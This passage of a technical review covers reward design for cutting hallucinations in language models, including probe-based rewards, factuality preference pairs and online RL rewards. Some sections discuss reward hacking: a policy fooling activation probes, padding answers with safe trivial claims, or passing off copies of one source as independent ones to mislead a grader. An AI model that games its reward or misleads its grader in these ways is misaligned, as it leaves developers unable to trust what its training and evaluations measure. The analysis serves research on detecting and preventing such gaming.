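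Zhao and colleagues then used the reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, which had to answer from a fixed set of documents. When graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wasn't used in the reward, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labelled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. This is evidence of better use of sources, but the reward didn't measure truth, and independent sources can share an error. A policy might also learn to present copies of one report as independent. To check for this, the team separated out questions where all the support came from one source. No honest answer to those questions can score above 3, so a higher score means the policy misled the grader or the grader made a mistake.

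A grader's mistakes are especially harmful when one verdict can cancel the whole reward. *RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes such a design for a shopping and services assistant at the Chinese company Meituan. The reward model checks for invented shops and products, wrong details about real ones, and unfounded advice. If it finds any of these, the answer gets no reward, however relevant the recommendations are.

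This reward model had an accuracy of 70.7%, against 67.3% for the best general language model tested. At that accuracy, the all-or-nothing rule could remove the reward from many sound answers or leave it in place for many false ones. The published figures don't show which mistake is more common. For all eight models, the F1 score equals 2a / (1 + a), where a is the accuracy, as it would if all the test answers belonged to one class. The training results measure how well the assistant predicts what users will click or order, so they don't establish that it hallucinated less.

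### Judges with written instructions

Poor instructions cause some judges to make mistakes even when they have the relevant knowledge. A popular remedy is to have a language model write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each question before it judges the answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this often reduced accuracy. On the factuality part of RewardBench 2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 69.1% of items without a rubric and 65.0% with its own rubrics. The model writes the rubric without seeing the answers, so it can't tailor the criteria to the details in dispute, and it may include superficial requirements.

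Eval-Skill instead produces one set of instructions for a whole subject area. A language model studies 100 labelled examples and proposes several workflows, which are procedures for comparing answers and deciding what takes priority. The system tests them on the same examples and keeps the best ones. It then adds principles for particular situations, tests the results again, and selects a final version. The judge receives this text with every question, and its weights don't change.

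| Judge | No added instructions | Simple skill | Eval-Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 54.2% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1% | 80.7% | 84.4% |

These scores measure factuality on examples the system hadn't used to write the instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 15 points without any new facts about the subjects of the questions, so missing knowledge can't explain all of its earlier errors. The same may be true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors on this part of the benchmark.

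Part of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark, however. The 100 examples come from the same source as the test items, so the instructions could reflect the labelling patterns of the models that labelled the examples, as well as general rules for spotting errors. Better instructions also can't supply facts that a judge lacks, which may be one reason Qwen3-8B remained 20 points behind.

### Scoring individual tokens

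Process reward models can show roughly where an error is, but they need text divided into steps, which free-form text often isn't. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained TokenHD, a detector that estimates the chance of an error at every token. The training texts are solutions to mathematics problems, so most of the "hallucinations" are logical mistakes and wrong intermediate results.

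Four language models marked the faulty passages in each solution. The team combined these marks, giving more weight to the models that agreed most closely with a small set of reference labels from GPT-5 and o3. The team then trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce the combined marks. Faulty tokens are rare, so a detector could achieve a low loss by marking almost nothing. To prevent this, the loss gives faulty tokens extra weight.

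On faulty solutions to the MATH-500 problems, the 8-billion-parameter detector had an F1 score of 64.6% at marking the right tokens. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, scored 55.1%, and o4-mini scored 71.4%. The detector left 98.7% of tokens in correct solutions unmarked, but that still means about five wrongly marked tokens in a 400-token solution. A reward that subtracted points for each marked token would therefore penalise longer solutions for their length.

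The detector's F1 score fell to between 41% and 49% on computer code written by the same model as the training solutions, and to between 22% and 28% on code by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding code to the training data raised these scores to between 57% and 74%. Because the detector's accuracy depends so much on the subject, the results for mathematics are weak evidence that a similar detector would find a wrong date in a biography. The reference labels also came from language models, although human raters gave their quality an average of 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics.

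### Rewards from a model's activations

All these graders read text, whereas *Features as Rewards*, by Prasad and colleagues, takes the reward from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Earlier research had found that activations can indicate whether a statement is doubtful even when the model states it confidently. A small classifier called a probe can learn to detect such signals. It is far less able than a full reward model to fit accidental patterns in the labels, and it needs much less computing power than a search-based judge.

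The four-step experiment used Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

1. **Finding doubtful claims.** Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the checkable claims in Gemma's answers, then used web search to label each one supported or hallucinated. One probe learned to locate claims and another to estimate whether each was hallucinated. In validation, the second probe had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that it gave a random hallucinated claim a higher score than a random supported one 94% of the time.
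2. **Reconsidering them.** When the second probe gives a high score, the policy receives the claim in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short response.
3. **Scoring the response.** Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, estimate whether a retraction or a correction has resolved the error. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's response. The reward is the probe's estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma gives as a judge.
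4. **Updating the policy.** A reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that earn more reward. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so an added constraint steers the policy towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Training accounts for only a small part of that reduction. For every 100 false claims the original Gemma makes, the trained policy alone makes 90. Inserting its retractions and corrections into the answer during generation removes another 35, apparently because the policy writes more cautiously once they are in its context. The retractions and corrections also directly resolve a net 13 false claims, leaving 42.

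The 58% figure therefore depends on running the probes whenever the model answers a question. It also includes a small gain from best-of-32 selection, in which the policy writes 32 responses to each doubtful claim and the probes help to choose one. If the user sees the responses separately instead of inserted into the answer, the reduction is 31%. The untrained Gemma also achieves about 31% with the probes and inserted responses. A developer who released only the trained weights would get the 10% reduction.

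At the threshold used in the experiment, the probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations, though 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinated. The policy corrected 22% of the hallucinations the probes caught and retracted another 36%. The system therefore corrected or retracted about a third of all hallucinations (0.56 × 0.58 ≈ 32%).

The policy reduced its errors while making almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original model (63.4 on average, against 63.6), although inserting the responses lowered the average to 59.1. Gemini rated the trained policy's answers better in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, so there was no sign of a loss in general quality. Accuracy on MMLU fell by two points, while most other benchmark scores barely changed.

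The strongest argument for the method is its low cost. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The $3,818 doesn't appear to include the Gemini labels needed to train the probes. The probes also outperformed another low-cost method, having Gemma grade its own responses from 1 to 10. When each method was used to choose among 256 responses to a claim, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

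### Whether a policy can learn to fool a probe

A policy could learn to score well on a probe without becoming more accurate. If the probe read the policy's own activations, training could change those activations until the probe no longer detected doubt, while the policy kept making the same false claims. Other researchers have shown that models can hide information from probes in this way.

The frozen copy of Gemma is the main safeguard. Training changes the policy but not the copy, so the policy can affect its reward only through the text it writes. The legibility and relevance scores make it harder to earn a reward with strange text that happens to trigger the probe.

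This doesn't rule out reward hacking. Some wordings of a false correction may produce the same activations as a true one, perhaps because they mention familiar names or sound as confident as an encyclopaedia, and the policy could learn to use them. The frozen copy also has the original model's misconceptions. If its activations for a false claim resemble those for a well-established fact, the probe is likely to reward the claim.

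The results suggest that the policy didn't exploit the probes' errors much. Gemini took no part in scoring responses during training, yet by its assessment the share of errors that the policy resolved rose over the run. If the policy had only been exploiting the probes' errors, that share should have stayed flat or fallen. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so the probes may have learned its mistakes, and Gemini would then count the same false corrections as successes. The team audited some of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

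The experiment covers one model and 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, the intended behaviour was easier for the policy to learn than evading the probes, and they accept that more training could change this. They also suggest using a grader that takes more compute when a probe's confidence is low. This would catch some errors in those cases but miss the probe's high-confidence errors.

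## Experiments that turn fact-checking scores into preference pairs

Graders that run during training have to score every new answer the policy generates. Doing all the checking before training takes less compute. Developers sample several answers to each prompt from a language model, score each one for factuality, pair a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one, and train on the pairs, usually with DPO. They don't need a separate reward model because the preference labels already reflect the factuality scores.

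The design also lets a team compare many loss functions or pairing rules without collecting new labels. The team trains every policy on the same labelled data, so differences between the policies can't come from the data.

### How length gets into the pairs

Suppose a model writes four biographies of a minor painter, and a claim checker returns these counts:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@20 |
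|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 75% | 0.56 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 88% | 0.50 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.40 |

Four answers make six pairs. If the developer ranks the answers by precision, the shorter answer is chosen in every pair. The chosen answers average about 7 claims and the rejected ones about 15. The policy can lower its loss on all six pairs by learning to stop sooner, whereas to learn which claims were false it would have to find different errors in each pair. Its precision would probably rise even if it learned only to stop sooner, since a model that writes less can keep to the facts it is most confident about.

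Ranking by F1@20 reverses all six labels. The longest answer is preferred every time, so the policy learns to write longer answers, even though the checker's verdicts on the claims haven't changed.

One remedy is to keep only pairs with similar numbers of claims. Allowing a difference of at most four claims would leave two of the six pairs, B with C and C with D, so the developer would have to sample more answers. Researchers can also count true and false claims separately after training. If the number of false claims falls and the number of true claims doesn't, the policy has done more than shorten its answers.

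### Labels from Wikipedia or from the model's own confidence

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested FactTune, an early version of the recipe, on biographies and medical questions. Llama-1-7B wrote ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people. The team used every possible pair of biographies of the same person except ties, which gave up to 45 pairs per person and about 13,000 in total. The medical set was about the same size.

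One set of labels came from FActScore, and the other was made without any reference text. For the second set, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the researchers grouped the answers that matched. A claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, and a biography's score was the average over its claims. The questions had to be specific because a vague one, such as "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", could produce "basketball" as well as "the cello". This would lower the claim's score even if the model could answer a more specific question consistently.

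This second score measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether its usual answer agrees with the claim. If a biography calls Ma a flautist and Llama answers "the cello" all 20 times, the false claim gets a perfect score. Such labels favour biographies that keep to subjects the model knows well, and favour true statements only indirectly.

The researchers trained Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-7B on the pairs and tested them on new people and medical conditions. Each baseline was the same model trained only to imitate the sampled answers. Compared with its baseline, Llama-2 trained with FActScore labels made fewer false claims per biography (2.0, down from 5.2) and more true ones (17.1, up from 12.2). In medical answers, its false claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and its true claims rose slightly. Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own preference-trained version, made 6.4 false claims and 19.0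 true ones per biography.

Shorter answers can't explain the gain for Llama-2, because its biographies contained slightly more claims than before. Length may explain more of the result for Llama-1, whose biographies shrank from 26 claims to 19, although the number of true claims rose by one. The confidence labels had a clearer drawback. They reduced Llama-2's false claims per biography to 2.1, but also reduced its true claims from 12.2 to 11.3. With Llama-1, they nearly halved the length of biographies and slightly increased false medical claims.

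FActScore supplied both the training labels and these counts, so Tian and colleagues also hired people to check answers from Llama-1 against Wikipedia. They found that the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. FActScore showed a similar gain for biographies but a larger one for medicine, at 27 points compared with the human checkers' 18. Most of the improvement therefore seems real, though some of the medical gain may come from wording that suits FActScore.

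The tuned models gave terser answers. For Llama-1, GPT-4 judged them less conversational than the baseline in 31 of 40 comparisons. In one example, the baseline gives the birthplace of the industrialist Mukesh Ambani as Mumbai and states how many shops his company runs. Both tuned models correctly give Aden and leave out the number of shops. Tian and colleagues checked that the facts in medical answers were relevant but didn't test whether the models still followed other kinds of instructions.

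### Separating factual prompts from the rest

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a general assistant. A fact-checking reward suits a request for a history of coffee, but it would penalise a story about a pig on the moon, even though the user who asked for it doesn't want facts.

The researchers began with a pilot in which Llama-2 7B wrote biographies. Before preference training, the model's FActScore was 39.1% without retrieved documents and 55.4% with them. Training it to prefer retrieval-based biographies (chosen) over ones written from memory (rejected) lowered its score to 23.5% and raised its false claims from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. When both answers came from the model's own memory and the one with the higher FActScore was chosen, the score was 41.6%.

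Lin and colleagues conclude that the retrieved answers contained facts the model hadn't learned, and that training on them led it to state things it couldn't verify. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that training on unfamiliar subjects encourages guessing. The labels in the failed experiment were mostly right, so accurate labels are not enough, and the policy must also be able to write the chosen answers from what it had already learned.

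FLAME applies this to both stages of training for Llama-2 70B. The model classifies each prompt as fact-seeking or not. In supervised training, fact-seeking prompts are paired with answers that the model wrote before fine-tuning, after seeing a few examples, and other prompts with human-written answers. For DPO, the model samples four answers to each prompt, and a judge scores how well they follow the instruction. These scores determine one set of preference pairs. For fact-seeking prompts, a retrieval-based checker adds a second set by preferring the answer with the highest share of correct facts over the one with the lowest. FLAME drops a factuality pair if the judge's scores for its two answers differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale. This filter probably limits the length problem too, since the judge is likely to give a very short answer a low score.

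The table shows FActScores on biographies and two sets of fact-seeking prompts. The win rate is the share of 805 general prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to those of the standard recipe in the first row.

| Supervised answers | Preference pairs | Win rate | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Instruction | 50.0% | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
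| Human | Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| Mixed | Instruction | 50.4% | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Mixed (FLAME) | Both | 51.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

The factuality pairs account for only part of FLAME's gain. On biographies, changing the supervised answers raised the score by 4.0 points, and adding the factuality pairs raised it by another 1.6. On the two broader sets, the pairs contributed more than the supervised answers. Factuality pairs alone made the model noticeably less helpful. Amatya and colleagues later reproduced FLAME's gain in factuality but not its claim to preserve helpfulness.

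Training on instruction pairs made biographies 22% longer than supervised training alone did, and raised the number of false claims from 26.8 to 35.0. Adding factuality pairs to the instruction pairs shortened answers to fact-seeking prompts by 4% to 8% and cut false claims by 13% to 17%, while answers to general prompts stayed the same length. For obscure people, the trained model avoided errors mostly by giving less detail.

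Before this training, Llama-2 70B was 53.1% accurate on biographies when shown five examples, and no trained version matched that score.

### Labelling single sentences

DPO can't easily use labels on single sentences. It needs two texts that follow the same context, because otherwise the constant Z doesn't cancel. The third sentences of two biographies follow different second sentences, so they don't form a valid pair.

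*FactAlign* avoids this by using Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. KTO takes its name from two psychologists who showed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It needs only a label of good or bad for each text. Leaving out the weights that balance the two classes, its loss is

good text: loss = 1 − σ( β × (r − z) )

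bad text: loss = 1 − σ( β × (z − r) )

Here r is log( π(text) / π₀(text) ), which measures how much more likely the text has become since training began. The reference point z is the policy's average KL divergence from the starting model. If β is 0.1, z is 5 and r is 15, the loss is 0.27 for good text and 0.73 for bad text. Training reduces the loss by raising r for good text and lowering r for bad text.

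*FactAlign* applies this loss to both whole answers and single sentences. It labels an answer good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence good only if the checker supports every claim in it. The sentence loss has twice the weight of the answer loss. In each of three rounds, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 30 prompts on each of 38 topics, and the current policy answered them. The training data also included general preference data. Without that data, the models overfitted and often repeated themselves.

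The baseline in each row of the next table is the model before this training. The last column is an estimate, found by multiplying the number of claims by the share that the checker didn't support.

| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 67 → 135 | 15 → 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 82 → 107 | 21 → 23 |
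| Llama-3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 122 → 133 | 34 → 29 |

Gemma's F1@100 improved most, but its answers contained nearly twice as many unsupported claims as before. The improvement is mainly an increase in detail, although the test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, which makes the extra length more defensible. Llama-3 shows a clearer gain in accuracy.

The threshold explains much of this. An answer with no errors still needs more than 60 claims to get an F1@100 above 0.75, so an error-free answer with 50 claims counts as bad. The sentence labels have the opposite effect. After one round of training, Gemma's precision was 78.4% with them, but without them it was 73.3%, below its starting level. *FactAlign* also reports that Gemma's helpfulness rose from 4.4 to 5.7 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while the other two models' scores barely changed. Amatya and colleagues found a gain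 in the released model but none when they retrained Gemma-2B without the general preference data.

### When the policy moves away from its data

*FactAlign* samples new answers in each round because fixed preference pairs go out of date as the policy changes. If a policy goes from making 67 claims per answer to making 135, the old data hardly covers the claims in the second half of its answers.

Gemma's F1@100 was 77.1 after one round and 86.5 after three. Extra passes over the first round's data made the model worse, so the gain didn't come just from longer training. The later rounds added both new prompts and new answers, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Comparing loss functions on fixed pairs can therefore show which one works better on those pairs, but a small lead may not last through longer training.

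### Correcting pairs that prefer a false answer

FactTune and FLAME build new pairs from a model's own answers. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, repair existing ones. Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a label h, which is 0 if a judge finds it factual and 1 if not. For each pair,

Δh = h(rejected) − h(chosen)

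In the F-DPO paper's example, a rater asked about the capital of Australia prefers a confident sentence about Sydney to the plain answer "Canberra". Here h is 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one, so Δh is −1. F-DPO swaps the chosen and rejected answers whenever Δh is −1. After the swaps, Δh is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 if both answers are factual or neither is.

The second change is to the DPO loss. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one:

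m = log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) )

loss = −log σ( β × (m − λ × Δh) )

With Δh at 0, this is ordinary DPO. With Δh at 1, the policy has to widen the gap by an extra λ to reach the same loss. The slope of the loss shows how hard each pair pushes the policy:

push = β × [ 1 − σ( β × (m − λ × Δh) ) ]

Suppose β is 0.1 and λ is 100, the value Chaduvula and colleagues recommend. At the start, m is 0, and an ordinary pair pushes at half the maximum strength while a factuality pair pushes at almost full strength. Once m reaches 30, the ordinary pair's push has dropped to 5% of the maximum, but the factuality pair's is still above 99%. The team found little benefit in raising λ further because the push is already close to its limit. The risk is that the policy keeps moving away from the starting model on these pairs long after ordinary DPO would have slowed.

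The margin also keeps the loss close to zero from the start for unswapped pairs where Δh stays at −1, so these pairs have almost no effect on training. The margin alone thus removes most of the harm from pairs like the one about Sydney, and the swap turns them into useful training examples. For Qwen2.5-14B, the judge counted 8.0% of answers as hallucinated with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with the swap, 3.2% with the margin and 0.8% with both.

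### What F-DPO improved

The training data were 45,000 pairs based on the Skywork preference set. Some of the answers contained two or three errors inserted by a language model. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers without consulting sources. It also graded the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and the team counted any answer scoring below 5 as a hallucination. The table shows the hallucination rates on held-out prompts from the same data and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts.

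| Model | Held-out: untrained | Held-out: DPO | Held-out: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: untrained | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
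| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On held-out prompts, F-DPO beat ordinary DPO for all seven models and beat the untrained model for six of them. Three runs of Llama-3.2-1B with different random seeds gave nearly the same result. This comparison of the two losses is good evidence that correcting the pairs helps. Five of the seven models got worse with ordinary DPO, which also supports the concern about preference labels.

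The gains mostly disappear on AlpacaEval, where the changes from the untrained model are small and mixed. Qwen3-8B, which had the largest drop on held-out prompts, got slightly worse. Qwen2.5-14B also improved on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, from 50.0% to 58.5% on the main measure. But every row of the published table gives the same figure for two different measures, so that result needs checking.

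Some of the held-out gain may not reflect better factual accuracy. In one example, GPT-4o-mini gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied with a request for help breaking an agency's encryption, on the grounds that it "promotes illegal and unethical actions". It gave the F-DPO model's partial refusal a 9. Learning to refuse such requests would lower the measured hallucination rate without making the model's factual claims more accurate.

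### A judge that also marks down vagueness

The instructions for labelling the training data are much stricter than those for the final grading. GPT-4o-mini had to label an answer 1 if it contained any false, unsupported or unverifiable statement, was vague, or left out critical facts. Vagueness and omission aren't hallucinations, so F-DPO trains against a broader set of faults than its name suggests.

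This strictness is justified because a judge that accepted vague answers would reward a policy for being vague. Marking down incomplete answers also counters the bias towards brevity in precision-based preference pairs.

The drawback is that one label now covers very different answers. The judge could mark "Canberra" as incomplete, which would give both answers in that pair a label of 1. F-DPO would then leave the pair as it was and train the policy to prefer Sydney. An honest "I'm not sure" could get the same label as an invented date and lose to any answer that the judge accepts. The rule may also make answers longer, but Chaduvula and colleagues don't report answer lengths.

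They do report helpfulness, again as graded by GPT-4o-mini. On held-out prompts, it rose for every model, including from 4.8 to 7.1 out of 10 for Qwen3-8B. Labels that penalise incomplete answers could produce such a gain without any change in factual accuracy. On AlpacaEval, helpfulness barely changed for most models and fell from 8.2 to 8.0 for Qwen3-8B. Separate labels for false, unverifiable and incomplete answers would let developers choose how heavily to penalise each fault and see which faults the training had reduced.

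## Online reinforcement learning that fact-checks the finished answer

In online reinforcement learning, a claim checker can check the claims in each answer the policy has just written, and a formula turns its verdicts into a reward. The formula matters more here than in training on fixed preference pairs, because training keeps reinforcing any kind of answer that the formula rewards too highly.

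### What each formula pays for

Suppose a policy writes three answers to a question about a bridge. Answer A makes 10 claims, and the checker supports 9 of them. Answer B makes 40 claims with 32 supported, and answer C makes a single supported claim. The table shows their scores under three formulas, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision, S / T | All-or-nothing | S / (1 + T) + 0.1 × ln(1 + S) |
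|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.05 |
| B | 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.13 |
| C | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.57 |

Precision ranks the answers C, A, B, from highest to lowest. The all-or-nothing reward goes only to C, so A, with one error, scores the same as B, with eight. The last formula reverses the precision ranking.

The formulas also differ in when an extra claim raises the reward. If the reward is precision, a new claim raises the expected reward when its chance of acceptance is higher than the answer's current precision, which is 90% for A. This discourages doubtful claims, but it also encourages padding the answer with safe, trivial ones. Adding ten claims such as "bridges carry traffic over obstacles" would raise A's precision from 90% to 95% without correcting its error.

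Under the last formula, the required chance of acceptance drops to about 73% for A and 69% for B. This threshold barely changes with the answer's length, so the formula keeps rewarding the addition of fairly safe claims. Adding 1 to T also slightly rewards detail, though the effect is large only for very short answers. An error-free answer scores 0.50 on that term with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.97 with thirty.

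An all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for extra claims. A model therefore can't make up for an error by adding platitudes, but every doubtful claim puts the whole reward at risk. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of acceptance, an answer with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 45% of the time, so leaving out detail is an easy way to pass. Long answers can also give GRPO little to learn from. At 95% per claim, a 40-claim answer passes only 13% of the time, and about a third of groups of eight would contain no passing answer.

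None of these formulas depends on whether the claims answer the question.

### Adding relevance to the reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem early. They asked a model in training who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail.

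The work, from Meta and the University of Washington, first appeared in 2025, and the team revised it in July 2026. It began with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer and which developers had trained mainly on mathematics and code. Across six sets of factual prompts, two reasoning models had lower average precision than their counterparts without such reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

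To train a model that reasons about facts, the team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 prompts in the style of real user requests, such as how anti-reflective coatings work. For 3,000 of them, the starting model wrote ten answers with reasoning, and the team fine-tuned it on the most precise one. The other 4,000 prompts served for GRPO, with this reward:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + S) + μ × R

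R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one written by the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the starting model, which first writes its own answer and then compares the two. An answer in the wrong format receives −1.

VeriScore supplies S and T, but the original program takes about two minutes per answer because it runs most steps one after another. The team cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and verdicts in parallel, with copies of Llama-3.3-70B on 32 GPUs.

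The table shows averages over the six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
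| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The team's main model was trained on precision and relevance. Its share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and it made 23% more supported claims. The detail term did not affect this result, because λ was 0.

Rewarding precision alone also increased detail instead of shortening the answers, probably because the model padded them with safe claims. The win rate fell to 43.5%. After adding the detail term, the team read the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant. Adding the relevance term mostly solved this. With λ at 0.1, the value in the bridge example, the model made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but GPT-4o again preferred the starting model's answers.

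Some padding may remain in the main model's answers. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-verified prompts, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. But GPT-4o preferred the new answers 47.1% of the time, the lowest rate among the six prompt sets. If the extra facts had all been useful, the win rate should have been higher. In a published example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model leaves this out but gives the hospital's street address twice.

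The team also trained a model by DPO on pairs with a large gap in precision and similar lengths. It reached 67.8% precision with 25.7 supported claims, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The team did not consider relevance when choosing the pairs, so the fairer comparison is with the model trained online on precision alone. That model was about two points more precise, made four more supported claims and had a win rate six points higher. Online training therefore helped somewhat, but the relevance term accounts for most of the difference in helpfulness between DPO and online training with the full reward.

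The final measurements used the original VeriScore with its own fine-tuned models, so the main model hadn't trained against exactly the same checker. But both versions search Google and split answers in much the same way, so they could share weaknesses. The team says it didn't check the answers by hand because of the cost. Amatya and colleagues have since set out to reproduce the result.

### One point if nothing contradicts the answer

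Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue that partial credit encourages reward hacking. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if no retrieved document contradicts the answer and 0 otherwise, so extra true statements can't make up for an error.

The training prompts are real user prompts that call for facts, and up to ten web pages were saved for each before training. During training, a keyword search picks out the passages closest to the policy's answer. Qwen3-32B then checks the whole answer against these passages at once, looking for contradictions. Because this method doesn't extract claims, it processes two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward in the same time.

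This test is more lenient than the all-or-nothing column in the bridge example, because answers A and B could both score 1 if the web pages don't mention their unsupported claims.

Searches seldom find evidence that contradicts a claim, but one contradiction fails the whole answer. If each claim has a 3% chance of contradiction, the rate that Song and colleagues found, an answer with 30 claims fails about 60% of the time, so training includes plenty of failures. This scheme also rewards shorter answers, because cutting the answer to 14 claims would lower its failure rate to about 35%, even if the remaining claims were no more accurate.

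The team trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO. In the next table, the error rate is the share of unsupported claims in biographies and in answers about other real people, places and things. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on general prompts, corrected for length.

| Training | 8B: error rate | 8B: AlpacaEval | 4B: error rate | 4B: AlpacaEval |
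|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% | 66.2% | 41.7% |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 53.0% | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| Online, judge's quality score | 65.4% | 55.0% | 68.1% | 42.3% |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% | 46.9% | 38.4% |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9% | 37.7% | 43.0% |

The team reports that Binary RAR lowered the 8B model's error rate by 39.3%, with almost no loss on AlpacaEval. The model averaged 62.2 across ten tests of general ability, up from 61.6 before training. Training with this reward also made both models abstain more often on short questions.

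Rewarding general quality slightly increased the error rate. The team explains this with an example in which correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

Answers got shorter. In biographies, the 8B model went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. Dropping claims at random would have left only about four correct ones, so the model dropped claims selectively. The evaluation counted unsupported claims as errors, even though the training reward didn't penalise them, so its results are good evidence that the model didn't simply switch to inventions that nobody could contradict. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini checked the claims instead of people.

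### Whether a binary signal is harder to exploit

The comparison with VeriScore favours Binary RAR less clearly than the table suggests. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe the rival reward as VeriScore alone, without a term for relevance. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the Meta team had already found that this version encourages padding and that adding a relevance term raises the win rate by about 11 points. Binary RAR was therefore compared with a version of the reward that the Meta team had already improved on. *Only Say What You Know* later used both methods as baselines and included detail and relevance in the VeriScore reward.

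The stopping rule may also have put the VeriScore run at a disadvantage. Training was to end when a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. The run ended after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, but by then the 8B model in the table had already lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval. An earlier checkpoint might have kept more of its quality, perhaps with a higher error rate.

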